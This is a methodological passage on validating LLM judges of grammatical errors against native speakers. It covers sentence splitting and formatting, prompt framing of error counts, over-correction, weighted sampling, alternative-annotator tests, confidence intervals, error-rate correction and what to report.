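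Medical researchers face this problem when they compare diagnostic tests. In discrepancy analysis, they give another test only to patients on whom two tests disagree. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of methods for judging tests without a perfect reference, says that researchers typically advise against discrepancy analysis because it gives biased estimates. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* uses a third test more carefully. The third test supported the new test in 55 of 86 disagreements and the established one in 31. The researchers reported these numbers but didn't use them to change any result, partly because they had run the third test only where the other two disagreed.

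## Formatting, sentence boundaries and prompt wording

An LLM judge and a native speaker can label a sentence differently even when they agree on the rules of grammar. Generated text contains headings, list items and formatting symbols, and it may stop mid-sentence when the model reaches a length limit. The instructions determine whether these count as errors. The judge and the speaker may not recognize these features if a program has split the text in the wrong places.

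### One error and four error rates

Suppose a model writes this passage and reaches its length limit at the end:

> **Growing tomatoes**
>
> Tomatoes need six hours of sun a day. They also needs regular water.
>
> - Rich, well-drained soil
>
> Plant them outdoors once the last frost has

The only grammatical error is "needs". A program that splits the text at line breaks and after periods produces five items, whose labels depend on the instructions:

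| Item | "Flag anything that isn't a complete, correct sentence" | "Flag grammatical errors, but accept headings, list items and cut-off endings" |
|---|---|---|
| Growing tomatoes | incorrect | correct |
| Tomatoes need six hours of sun a day. | correct | correct |
| They also needs regular water. | incorrect | incorrect |
| Rich, well-drained soil | incorrect | correct |
| Plant them outdoors once the last frost has | incorrect | correct |
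| **Error rate** | **80%** | **20%** |

If the judge followed the first instructions perfectly and the native speakers followed the second perfectly, they would agree on only two of the five items, and the judge's precision would be 0.25.

A program that ignores line breaks and splits only after periods produces three items. The first is "Growing tomatoes Tomatoes need six hours of sun a day." and the last is "Rich, well-drained soil Plant them outdoors once the last frost has". Even people given the second instructions would probably flag all three, an error rate of 100%, because nothing shows them where the heading and the list item end. If the researcher instead deletes the heading, the list item and the unfinished sentence, two sentences remain and the error rate is 50%.

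### Headings, lists and stray symbols

No published study seems to have measured how often formatting makes LLM judges and native speakers disagree about sentence labels. Studies of other tasks show how the problem arises, but their figures can't be used to estimate how often it affects a judge.

*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* gives an example from ScaLA, the Icelandic test made by altering sentences. Many of its sentences come from transcripts of parliamentary speeches, which include notes such as "Forseti hringir" ("Speaker rings") when the speaker of the house rings a bell. One such note interrupts a sentence labeled correct. A judge that flags the sentence loses a point, although an annotator who doesn't know the convention might well flag it too.

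Sentence splitters have trouble with text that isn't made of ordinary sentences. *BoundRL* (2025) describes one that cut a block of structured data in two, joining the first half to the sentence before it and the second half to the list after it. A method based on this splitter exactly matched the correct divisions only 2.7% of the time on one collection and 5.2% on another, even though it had access to the correct labels. These texts were unusually structured, so an ordinary article should cause far fewer mistakes.

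Using an LLM to split the text carries a different risk. *Segment Any Text* (2024) had to align the LLMs' output with the original because the models sometimes altered the text. If an LLM corrects a wrong ending while splitting, neither the judge nor the native speakers will see the error.

Models also make formatting mistakes. *LatentMD* (2026) tested nine LLMs on Markdown, a system that uses symbols such as asterisks and backticks for formatting. In 38.0% of the main test's outputs, the content was correct but a formatted block began or ended in the wrong place. The test was designed to find this fault, so the fault is probably rarer in everyday answers. It can also be invisible on the displayed page, so a judge reading the raw text may see an error that a person reading the page does not.

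Headings can be hard to analyze even when they are formatted correctly, because they often leave out words that full sentences need. In *Weakly Supervised Headline Dependency Parsing* (2023), a standard parser incorrectly analyzed 56% of 50 sampled headlines. A modern LLM would probably do better, but it would still have to identify the text as a headline.

### Text cut short

Sometimes the researchers' own software cuts off the text. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a study of questions about Indian financial regulation, 13.4% of the 4,128 judged answers were exactly as long as the storage limit for the model that wrote them. Most of these were presumably cut off. The share at the limit ranged from 0.3% for two models to 31.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose limit was 200 characters.

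A separate length limit on the judge's input had shortened the answer or the reference answer in 449 cases. When the researchers removed this limit and reran the judge, 52 of those verdicts (12%) changed, 33 to incorrect and 19 to correct. The judge was assessing content, so this figure doesn't apply to language errors. A judge of grammar could be affected more, since cutting off the end of any sentence can make it ungrammatical.

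### Spaces and punctuation

Many collections of learners' errors circulate as tokenized text, in which a program has put spaces around punctuation marks, as in "I agree , but not completely ." An LLM judge given this text may flag spaces that the writer never typed. In *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction*, Staruch, Graliński and Dzienisiewicz (2025) restored normal spacing in four common English collections.

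Punctuation causes disagreement when only one of the judges is supposed to check it. *Evaluating Syntactic Properties of Seq2seq Output with a Broad Coverage HPSG* (2018) compared people with a rule-based parser, not an LLM. Two linguistics students labeled 100 machine-translated sentences that the parser had rejected, and found 40 of them grammatical. The students ignored punctuation and the parser didn't, but the study doesn't report how many of the 40 disagreements this explains.

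An LLM judge may report many punctuation errors. In *KoGEC* (2025), GPT-4o classified the errors that two models left in Korean text after correcting it. Punctuation made up 43.8% of the errors for one model and 52.3% for the other, and word spacing was the second most common type. If native speakers had checked the same text for grammar alone, about half of the judge's reports would have counted as false alarms.

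Even when both sides check punctuation, people may not know the rules. In *CLFEC*, a study of Chinese professional writing, Kai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say that native speakers often overlook errors such as a comma between adjacent quotations or book titles unless they check the text against explicit rules. A judge that enforces the rule against such commas will seem to over-flag.

### Sentences without their context

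Some errors can't be detected from a single sentence. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) describes a machine translation that used two different names for the same festival in consecutive sentences. The second sentence, with "2016 Python Cultural Festival", looks fine by itself. Raters found human translations more accurate than machine translations when they saw whole documents, but had no clear preference when they saw single sentences in random order.

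Missing context can also make correct text look wrong. Annotators for *Automatic Annotation of Grammaticality in Child-Caregiver Conversations* (2024) had to take the conversation into account, so "An apple" counts as grammatical when the child has just said "I want an apple". A judge that sees only the fragment might flag it as an error.

A fair comparison therefore gives the judge and the speakers the same amount of context.

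### Telling the judge how many errors to expect

Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, tested how a number in the prompt affects the number of errors a model reports. The test used 123 four-sentence passages from essays by learners of English, and a human annotator found three to seven errors in each. The models had to list the errors and give a total, but did not have to label individual sentences.

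Six models received each passage with five different prompts. One asked whether the text had any grammatical errors, and another stated that it had some. The other three stated that it had "exactly" a certain number of errors, which was the annotator's count, two more or two fewer. The table shows how far the models' average totals were from the annotator's count.

| Model | No number given | Told two too few | Told two too many | Shift between low and high number |
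|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +1.2 | −1.7 | +2.0 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.3 | −1.3 | +2.0 | 3.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.2 | −1.6 | +2.0 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | −1.7 | +1.9 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −2.1 | −2.6 | −2.4 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.8 | −3.0 | −2.9 | 0.1 |

The low and high numbers were four apart, and the GPT and Claude models moved by 82% to 94% of that gap. The Gemini models hardly moved, but they reported too few errors with every prompt.

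Yang also gives standardized effect sizes, which divide the average change by its standard deviation across passages. Compared with giving no number, giving the low number had a large effect on GPT-5.4 (−2.54) and on GPT-4o and the two Claude models (between −1.05 and −1.34), and a smaller effect on the Gemini models (−0.35 and −0.30). Merely stating that the text had errors added only about 0.6 errors to the totals of GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku and had no clear effect on the other models.

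Telling the models how many errors a passage contained made them look much better than they were. On 83 passages for which the models also wrote a corrected text, the score for reporting the right number of errors rose by 0.22 on average, while the score for making the right corrections rose by only 0.04.

One passage shows how GPT-4o reached the number of errors it was told to expect. The annotator had marked four errors, including "theirselves". When the prompt gave no number, GPT-4o reported only "theirselves". When told to expect six errors, it reported six by adding four complaints about spaces before punctuation marks and one about the article before "depression", where the original wording was standard. It still missed the other three errors the annotator had marked.

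The spaces that Yang says GPT-4o invented may have been real. The paper prints the passages with normal spacing, but the models may have received tokenized text, which has a space before each period. GPT-4o quoted "at all ." with such a space, and Claude Haiku listed four spacing problems in another passage when the prompt didn't say how many errors to find. Tokenized text could also explain part of GPT-5.4's excess of 7.3 errors, since four sentences would have at least four of these spaces. The number in the prompt would still matter, because GPT-4o reported the spaces only when it was told to find six errors.

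A prompt for sentence labels could have a similar effect if it said, for example, that about one sentence in ten contains an error. The judge might then flag about a tenth of the sentences whatever the true rate was. Yang didn't test this, but there is no good reason to risk it by giving a rate in the prompt.

### Asking for leniency

Asking a judge that over-flags errors to be more lenient can fail, as Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) found in *Real-World Summarization* using short LLM-written summaries of hotel descriptions. Their error categories were mainly factual: information that wasn't in the description, misrepresented it or contradicted it. The study therefore provides little evidence about grammar.

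Two groups of native English speakers marked errors in the summaries, and so did GPT-4o:

| Hotel descriptions | First group of people | Second group of people | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 176 marks | 154 marks | 258 marks |
| Shorter | 144 marks | 161 marks | 298 marks |

When the researchers asked the models to be more lenient and showed them an example of a correct summary, the number of marks went up. They don't say by how much, and they made both changes together, so the example may have caused the increase rather than the request.

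The human marks are a poor standard here. Only 24% of the annotators passed the attention checks, and experts who reviewed a sample of the marks found that slightly over half did not identify real errors. GPT-4o marked far more than these annotators, who were already marking too much. o3-mini marked far too little, so asking for leniency would be the wrong fix for some judges even if it worked.

### Correct sentences rewritten for style

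Models that correct text often change sentences that have no errors. If a researcher asks a model to correct each sentence and counts every changed sentence as incorrect, some correct sentences will be mislabeled. For example, a model might change "We started the meeting at nine" to "The meeting commenced at nine", even though the original has no error.

Kai and colleagues measured this on error-free Chinese paragraphs. With a plain prompt, four large models made 0.33 to 0.46 changes per 100 characters, or roughly two in a paragraph of average length. Paragraphs that did contain language errors had 0.47 errors per 100 characters, so DeepSeek-V3.2 changed the error-free text at nearly that rate. The models made these changes despite explicit instructions, often on the grounds that the new wording was "more formal" or "more standard".

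However, a change that nobody asked for may still be needed. Staruch and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B to remove only the extra spaces from learners' sentences that people had already corrected, but it also changed the text of 6% to 8% of the sentences. The researchers checked samples from three collections and found that 72% to 81% of the changed sentences had needed correction, while 3% to 12% of the changes were optional and 10% to 13% were wrong. These were learners' sentences, so they probably had more overlooked errors than the professional Chinese texts.

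Finding an error and correcting it well are also separate skills. In *Integration of LLM Quality Assurance into an NLG System* (Chen, Heininger and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 proofread computer-generated basketball reports. Its precision in finding ungrammatical German text was 96%, but only 31% of its German revisions counted as improvements. The researchers noticed that many of the bad suggestions were unwanted changes to error-free text. Both figures are based on GPT-4's own judgments, so the 96% mostly measures GPT-4's agreement with itself.

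Human labels can also mix style with grammar. A test based on the Icelandic Error Corpus counts a sentence as incorrect if proofreaders changed anything in it. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* found 39 stylistic corrections in a sample of 250 items.

### What cleaning and rewording can fix

Cleaning the text should remove most disagreements about stray symbols, extra spaces, cut-off endings and wrongly joined lines. It is also the safest remedy, because it doesn't depend on the judge following an instruction. But cleaning too much can hide real errors. For example, a program that tidies all spacing would hide a model's failure to put a space after a comma.

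The instructions can settle whether headings, fragments and punctuation count if the judge and the speakers get the same instructions. In *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs* (2024), annotators had to label a sentence ungrammatical if it had a typo, if it described something that made no sense, or if it "just sounds weird". A judge compared with these annotators would need the same broad definition. An option for items that can't be labeled, as METC's annotators had, would also help with fragments.

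Style is harder to settle by instruction. *PaperDoctor* (2026), a system that reviews scientific papers, prompts its model to report clear mistakes as "errors" and possible improvements as "suggestions". A researcher could then count only the errors. This seems more promising than telling the model to ignore style, because it can list stylistic changes as suggestions, but it may still report some of them as errors.

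Better examples in the prompt can help. In *Encode Errors* (2026), choosing them more carefully reduced a small model's false corrections in Romanian by 28%, from 1,603 to 1,153.

Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026), in *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, had a model correct each sentence eight times and kept only the changes that it made repeatedly. They tested three small models on an English collection with few errors:

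| Model | Precision, one correction | Precision, with voting | Recall, one correction | Recall, with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 29% | 41% | 64% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 38% | 62% | 33% |
| Qwen3 8B | 36% | 42% | 54% | 47% |

Voting made every model more precise but also made it miss more errors, and more than half of the remaining changes still didn't match the human corrections. Some of those changes may have been right, as in the sentences that Staruch and colleagues checked. Someone who knows the language has to read the sentences to find out, because cleaner text or a better prompt can't settle it. The same goes for errors that the judge doesn't recognize and phrases that native speakers disagree about.

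## Designing and reporting a check against native speakers

Researchers who use LLM judges outside English often don't check them in every language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveys papers in the ACL Anthology, a large archive of research on language technology. A search of titles and abstracts found 650 papers that mention LLM judges. Only 49 also mention several languages or languages with little data, and 33 of those 49 use an LLM to evaluate text or other output.

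| How the 33 papers check the judge | Papers |
|---|---|
| Against people's judgments or reference labels, in at least one language | 23 |
| Only for consistency with itself | 2 |
| Not at all | 8 |

The survey's detailed table is less encouraging than these totals. It shows only 15 of the 33 papers comparing the judge with people or reference labels in every language they cover. Another eight make such a comparison, but two do so only in English, three do so in only some of their languages, and three don't make clear which languages they checked. One of the two English-only checks was for a judge of dialogues in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese. Eight papers have no check, and three of these judge text in languages with little data, including Nepali and Yoruba.

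Most of these judges assessed translations, summaries or answers to questions, so the survey doesn't show how often researchers check judges of language errors. It also counts any comparison with people as a check, even one too small or badly designed to be very useful.

### One set of instructions

Before anyone labels a sentence, the researcher has to choose a standard of correctness. A prescriptive standard makes sense for a government website, and professional linguists may apply it more reliably than other native speakers. For a chatbot, it probably matters more whether ordinary speakers find the text natural. A researcher who cares about both can ask two questions about each sentence: whether it breaks a rule, and whether a native speaker would write it that way. Each question then gets its own four-cell table, so that wrong endings and translated idioms aren't counted together.

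The speakers and the judge should get the same instructions and the same context. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 models with human annotators on 20 datasets, using the annotators' original instructions as the prompt wherever possible. The researchers added only that the model had to answer with one of the permitted labels and not explain its answer.

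Practice sentences are the best place to sort out unclear instructions. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, the study that included Upper Sorbian, four annotators discussed every unclear example, extended their guidelines each time, and then reviewed all their scores. This probably made the scores more consistent, but each text ended up with a single score, so we can't tell how often the annotators would have disagreed. If speakers discuss about 30 practice sentences and then label the real sample independently, the researcher gets both clear instructions and a measure of human agreement.

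### Sampling flagged and unflagged sentences

The sample should include text in every language and from every model that the judge will assess, because a judge may be better at finding one model's errors than another's.

Choosing sentences at random is simplest, but it wastes the speakers' time when errors are rare. If one sentence in 100 contains an error, a random sample of 200 will include about two sentences with errors. Speakers will find more errors for the same amount of work if the researcher fills more of the sample with sentences that the judge flagged. The sample must still include unflagged sentences, and the researcher must weight the results to correct for the extra flagged ones.

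Suppose a model has written 10,000 sentences and the judge has flagged 800 of them. Native speakers label a random 160 of the flagged sentences and a random 184 of the unflagged ones. Each flagged sentence in the sample then represents 5 sentences (800/160), and each unflagged one represents 50 (9,200/184).

| | In the sample | Weight | Estimate for all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and incorrect (TP) | 100 | 5 | 500 |
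| Flagged but correct (FP) | 60 | 5 | 300 |
| Unflagged but incorrect (FN) | 10 | 50 | 500 |
| Unflagged and correct (TN) | 174 | 50 | 8,700 |

Without the weights, recall would be 100/110 = 0.91 and specificity 174/234 = 0.74. With the weights, recall is 0.50 and specificity 0.967, the same as in the 200-sentence example at the start. Precision is 0.625 either way because it depends only on flagged sentences. The last column also gives the error rate of the whole text, (500 + 500)/10,000 = 10%.

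A sample like this measures precision well but recall poorly, because each missed error counts 50 times. If the speakers had found five errors among the unflagged sentences instead of ten, recall would have been 0.67, and if they had found 15, it would have been 0.40. A researcher who mainly wants to know what the judge misses should use more of the labels on unflagged sentences. It may help to run a second judge on those sentences, oversample the ones it flags, and weight them separately.

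### Speakers who can't see the verdicts

At least three native speakers should label each sentence, because two who disagree leave no majority. They should work independently and without seeing the judge's verdicts. The researcher should mix the flagged and unflagged sentences and not tell the speakers how many the judge flagged, since people who expect half the sentences to be wrong may look harder for errors.

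The Upper Sorbian study hid both the judge's scores and the names of the models from its annotators. Its results also give a reason to limit the information given to the judge. The judges scored how faithfully short texts reported a set of facts, some of them deliberately false. When the researchers told DeepSeek V4 Pro which facts were real, altered or invented, its average score rose by 0.148 on a scale from 1 to 5, and its weighted kappa with the annotators fell from 0.592 to 0.499. Kimi K3, another judge, hardly changed. Judging language errors doesn't require knowing which model wrote a sentence, so the prompt shouldn't mention it.

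Speakers will disagree about some sentences, and the researcher should keep those sentences in the results. Suppose three speakers label the original 200 sentences as follows:

| Speakers who mark the sentence incorrect | Sentences | Sentences the judge flags |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 1 | 15 | 3 |
| 0 | 165 | 3 |

If the majority decides, 20 sentences are incorrect. The judge flags ten of them, along with six that the majority accepts. It finds two-thirds of the errors that all three speakers marked, but only a quarter of those that two marked. One speaker also marked three of the judge's six false positives as incorrect. Dropping the 23 sentences on which the speakers disagreed would raise recall from 0.50 to 0.67 and precision from 0.625 to 0.73, even though the judge would be no better.

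### Sentences for tuning the prompt and for testing it

Researchers often revise a prompt until the judge's labels match the speakers'. Some of the improvement may come from wording that happens to suit those sentences, so the final test needs sentences that weren't used to revise the prompt.

The Upper Sorbian study did this with 540 texts for tuning the prompt and another 108 that the annotators scored after the prompt was final. The researchers tuned the prompt with DeepSeek, then tried it on other models. The table gives the weighted kappa between each judge and the annotators for factual accuracy.

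| Judge | 540 tuning texts | 108 later texts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low reasoning | 0.776 | 0.755 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 0.744 | 0.739 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning | 0.700 | 0.750 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 |

Only DeepSeek did much worse on the later texts. The researchers suspect that they had fitted the prompt too closely to DeepSeek's behavior on the first sample. This is plausible, though with only 108 texts, chance may explain part of the drop. The choice of judge affected the study's main result. When the input facts were false, DeepSeek's faithfulness scores were 0.177 points lower, while Kimi's were only 0.049 lower.

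These figures are for factual accuracy, not language errors. The same judges agreed less well with the annotators on fluency, where Kimi's weighted kappa was 0.553 and DeepSeek's was 0.456. Both were stricter than the annotators, by an average of 0.50 and 0.72 points respectively.

Choosing between judges is also a kind of tuning. If a researcher tries five judges on the same sentences and reports only the best one, part of its lead may be luck. The remedy is again to choose the judge on one set of sentences and test it on another. Running the final judge twice is also worthwhile. In the Upper Sorbian study, repeating an identical prompt on the 540 texts changed 11.1% of DeepSeek's scores and 8.9% of Kimi's.

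### Testing whether a judge can replace a speaker

Once the labels are in, a researcher may want to know whether the judge is as good as one more native speaker. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test for this. Applied to sentence labels, it works as follows:

1. At least three people label the same sentences. Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 items, and at least 30.
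2. The researcher sets one person aside. For each sentence, the researcher calculates what share of the remaining people agree with the judge, and what share agree with the person set aside.
3. The judge gets a point if its share is at least as high as the person's, and the person gets a point if theirs is at least as high as the judge's. Both get a point for a tie. Dividing each total by the number of sentences gives two rates.
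4. A paired t-test checks whether the judge's rate is higher than the person's rate minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects how much cheaper the judge is. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 if the people are experts, 0.15 if they are trained annotators and 0.1 if they are crowdworkers.
5. The researcher repeats this with each person set aside in turn, then applies a correction for running several related tests (the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure).
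6. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the people, which means two out of three.

The test assumes that the remaining speakers' labels are a good guide to the right answer, so the judge loses a point if it finds an error that all the speakers missed.

Rare errors cause a more serious problem. In the table above, 15 sentences have a single mark. If each of the three speakers made five of those marks, a judge that never flags anything loses to each speaker on the 12 sentences that all three marked, wins on the five that only that speaker marked, and ties on the other 183. The judge's rate is 188/200 = 94%, and the speaker's is 195/200 = 97.5%. The gap of 3.5 points is significantly smaller than the smallest suggested allowance, ten points, so a judge that finds no errors passes against all three speakers.

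Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this flaw, and something similar happened in their results. In one dataset of summaries, experts gave the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time. Mistral 7B passed the test for consistency, apparently because it also gave the top score very often. Yet across the whole dataset, its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts'. Most of the other models failed on both consistency and fluency.

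To solve this, they weight each item by the inverse of its majority label's frequency, so that the few incorrect sentences together count as much as the many correct ones. With these weights, the judge that never flags anything fails at all three suggested allowances. By a rough calculation, the judge from the 200-sentence example passes with an allowance of 0.2 and fails with 0.1. Because the result can depend on the allowance, the researcher should choose it before seeing any labels.

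The test also needs the same people to label all or most of the sentences, which is hard to arrange in a large project. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its test repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human labels for each one, and replaces one of the three with the judge's label. It then compares Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance, before and after the replacement. By default, the judge passes if it is clear that disagreement (1 minus alpha) rises by less than a tenth.

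In the constructed example, alpha for the three speakers is 0.61, so a judge passes only if it lowers alpha by at most 0.04. The judge that never flags anything lowers it to about 0.28 and fails. The judge in the example lowers it to about 0.54 and also fails, although it would easily pass the unweighted version of the earlier test. The newer test seems safer for rare errors because its measure of agreement already accounts for uneven labels.

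Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items are often enough, but that yes/no labels require more. They advise against using the test when alpha among the people is below 0.2, because in their simulations even a judge that answered at random could pass when alpha was below 0.1. They tried 18 models on 20 datasets, none of which had labels for language errors. The judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and in 95 with whichever prompt worked best for each judge. The 95 is probably too high, because the researchers picked the best prompt after seeing the results.

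Some languages have only one available expert. In that case, Calderon and colleagues suggest recruiting less expert speakers and testing whether the judge or the speakers agree more with the expert. This test shows whether the judge is a better substitute for the expert than those speakers are, but not whether a second expert would have agreed with the first.

### How certain the figures are

Passing either test doesn't show how many errors the judge misses. A researcher can estimate that from the four cells, but an estimate from 200 sentences could be far off by chance. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the original example, using the Wilson method, which works better than the usual formula for small samples and for proportions near 0 or 1.

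| Measure | Sentences | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 184 of 200 | 0.92 | 0.87 to 0.95 |
| Specificity | 174 of 180 | 0.967 | 0.93 to 0.98 |
| Precision | 10 of 16 | 0.625 | 0.39 to 0.82 |
| Recall | 10 of 20 | 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.70 |

Raw agreement has a narrower interval than recall because it uses all 200 sentences, while recall uses only the 20 incorrect ones. With so few, the judge could be finding fewer than a third of the errors or more than two-thirds. Narrowing the interval for recall to about 0.40 to 0.60 would take around 100 incorrect sentences, which at this error rate means a random sample of about 1,000. The interval for raw agreement includes 90%, the score a judge would get by never flagging anything.

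These intervals assume sentences are independent. Sentences from the same text often aren't, because a model that gets a name's case ending wrong once may do so throughout. A researcher can allow for this by resampling whole texts instead of single sentences and seeing how much the results vary. The Upper Sorbian study similarly kept all texts based on the same facts together when it resampled. Weighted samples also need resampling, separately for flagged and unflagged sentences, because the Wilson method doesn't account for the weights.

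### Estimating the error rate of new text

Most researchers want to use the judge on text that no speaker has labeled. The share of sentences it flags is usually a poor estimate of the error rate, but recall and specificity can correct it. Let e be the true error rate. The judge flags some of the incorrect sentences and, by mistake, some of the correct ones:

flag rate = recall × e + (1 − specificity) × (1 − e)

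Solving for e gives

e = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1).

If the example's judge flags 15% of the sentences in a new text, then e = (0.15 + 0.967 − 1) / (0.50 + 0.967 − 1) = 0.117/0.467 = 25%. As a check, if 250 of 1,000 sentences are incorrect, the judge finds half of them (125) and wrongly flags one in 30 of the 750 correct ones (25). That makes 150 flags, or 15%.

If the judge flags less than 3.3% of a text, the formula gives a negative number, so the estimate is set to zero. A zero estimate means that false alarms alone could account for all the flags, but the text may still contain errors.

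The correction dates from 1978, when Rogan and Gladen published it for medical screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges and add a confidence interval. (They estimate the share of correct answers, so their "sensitivity" corresponds to specificity here, and their "specificity" to recall.) The interval combines the uncertainty about the flag rate, recall and specificity. With n new sentences, and with 20 incorrect and 180 correct sentences in the check, the standard error is approximately

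The standard error of e, the error rate corrected for the judge's recall and specificity, is approximately √[flag rate × (1 − flag rate)/n + e² × recall × (1 − recall)/20 + (1 − e)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/180] / (recall + specificity − 1), where n is the number of sentences used to estimate the flag rate, and native speakers marked 20 sentences in the check as containing errors and 180 as error-free.

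If the new text has 2,000 sentences, an interval for the flag rate alone runs from about 13% to 17%, which is narrow but doesn't include the estimate of 25%. Lee and colleagues' interval, which includes some small-sample adjustments, runs from about 14% to 39%. Finding more incorrect sentences for the check would narrow this interval, but having the judge label another 10,000 sentences would hardly change it, because around four-fifths of the variance comes from the estimate of recall.

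Lee and colleagues therefore recommend choosing how many correct and incorrect items to include in the check. With 100 of each and the same recall and specificity, the interval would shrink to about 15% to 33%, even though the speakers would still label only 200 sentences. But nobody knows which sentences are incorrect until the speakers have read them. A researcher could reuse errors from an earlier check of similar text, but taking only errors that the judge had flagged would push the recall estimate towards 1 and make it useless.

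The correction also assumes the speakers' labels are correct. If the speakers overlook errors, the result estimates how many errors they would have marked, not how many the text contains.

A researcher who can have native speakers label part of the new text doesn't need this formula. The researcher can estimate the error rate directly from the weighted sample described earlier, without assuming anything about how the judge performs on other text.

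### When recall and specificity change

The formula works for a text with more or fewer errors than the one in the check if the judge's recall and specificity stay the same. They may change if the errors are of a different kind. A judge that catches wrong endings but misses translated idioms will have lower recall on text from a model whose errors are mostly translated idioms.

If the judge's recall differs between two models, using the same value for both can reverse the result of a comparison. In the following constructed example, the judge misses a larger share of model B's errors than of model A's, perhaps because the judge and model B were trained on similar text. The researcher has measured recall only on model A, where it is 0.50, and uses that value for both models. Specificity is 0.967 for both.

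| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 20% | 25% |
| Judge's true recall | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Share of sentences flagged | 12.7% | 10.0% |
| Corrected error rate, assuming recall of 0.50 | 20% | 14.3% |

Model B makes more errors but seems to make fewer, and the correction has widened the false gap from 2.7 points to 5.7.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that when judges mark exam answers as right or wrong, their accuracy can depend on which model wrote the answers. On biology questions, recall + specificity − 1 for Mistral Large was 0.38 when it judged answers by Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 0.09 when it judged answers by Gemma 3 12B. The second value is barely distinguishable from chance, and dividing by it would multiply any error in the flag rate by more than ten. In one biology comparison, using one model's figures for both ranked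 the wrong model higher with high confidence. On mathematics questions, the same judge's values for the two models were closer, at 0.52 and 0.40.

Fiedler recommends calculating recall + specificity − 1 separately for each model and reporting the difference between models with an interval. If the interval excludes zero, the models shouldn't share a correction. If it includes zero, sharing may still be wrong, because a small sample can easily miss a real difference. This check requires speakers to label some of every model's text, so a shared correction saves much less work than it would without the check.

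A check on a different task is even weaker evidence. JUDGE-BENCH, released by Bavaresco and colleagues, contains 20 datasets with human judgments on more than 70,000 items. One dataset, CoLA, has English sentences labeled acceptable or not, and a related one has labels for 63 grammatical properties. The table shows how well two models from 2024 or earlier agreed with people on these and other tasks. The first three rows give Cohen's kappa, and the last two give a rank correlation.

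| Task | GPT-4o | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability of sentences (CoLA) | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Grammatical properties (CoLA-grammar) | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Following instructions | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| English-German translations, WMT 2020 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| English-German translations, WMT 2023 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Kappas aren't strictly comparable across rows, but the models can be compared within a row, and their order reverses between the first two rows. A researcher who picked GPT-4o for its results on grammatical properties would have got the worse of these two judges of acceptability. The two translation rows suggest that agreement can change a lot between sets of texts even when the task is the same, though the human scores may also have differed in quality.

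Bavaresco and colleagues also found that every model agreed better with people on text written by people than on text generated by models, though this may be partly because the tasks differed. The finding is still a reason not to rely on a check that used learners' essays or sentences from linguistics articles if the judge will assess generated text. The models they tested are old, so the scores are out of date, but newer judges need a check on the actual task just as much.

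### What to report

A reader should be able to recalculate the results and see what the disagreements were about. A report therefore needs:

- The four cells for each language and for each model that wrote the text, along with any sampling weights. Totals across languages can hide a judge that works well in German and badly in Estonian.
- How often the speakers agreed with one another before any discussion, given separately for "correct" and "incorrect", and preferably each speaker's labels.
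- The annotators' native language and regional variety, their training, and how the researchers recruited and paid them. The checklist in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* also asks about conflicts of interest, such as annotators who work for the company whose model they are assessing.
- The judge's full prompt and the speakers' full instructions, in the language in which they received them, and the number of sentences in each request. Tang and Qu, for example, sent their pairs in groups of 12.
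- The exact version of the judge, the dates on which it ran, its settings, and the number of runs. Companies can change or withdraw a model, and then nobody can repeat the check.
- What the researchers did with unusable replies. Bavaresco and colleagues replaced them with random labels, which lowers the agreement of a model that often refuses to answer.
- The rule for splitting the text into sentences, and what the researchers did with headings, list items and unfinished sentences.
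- How many sentences the researchers used to tune the prompt, and which other prompts and judges they tried.
- Intervals for recall and specificity. A corrected error rate needs its own interval and should appear next to the uncorrected flag rate.
- Examples of errors the judge missed, correct sentences it flagged, and sentences on which the speakers disagreed, with translations and the speakers' reasons. The researchers should pick these at random, because the most striking mistakes are rarely typical.
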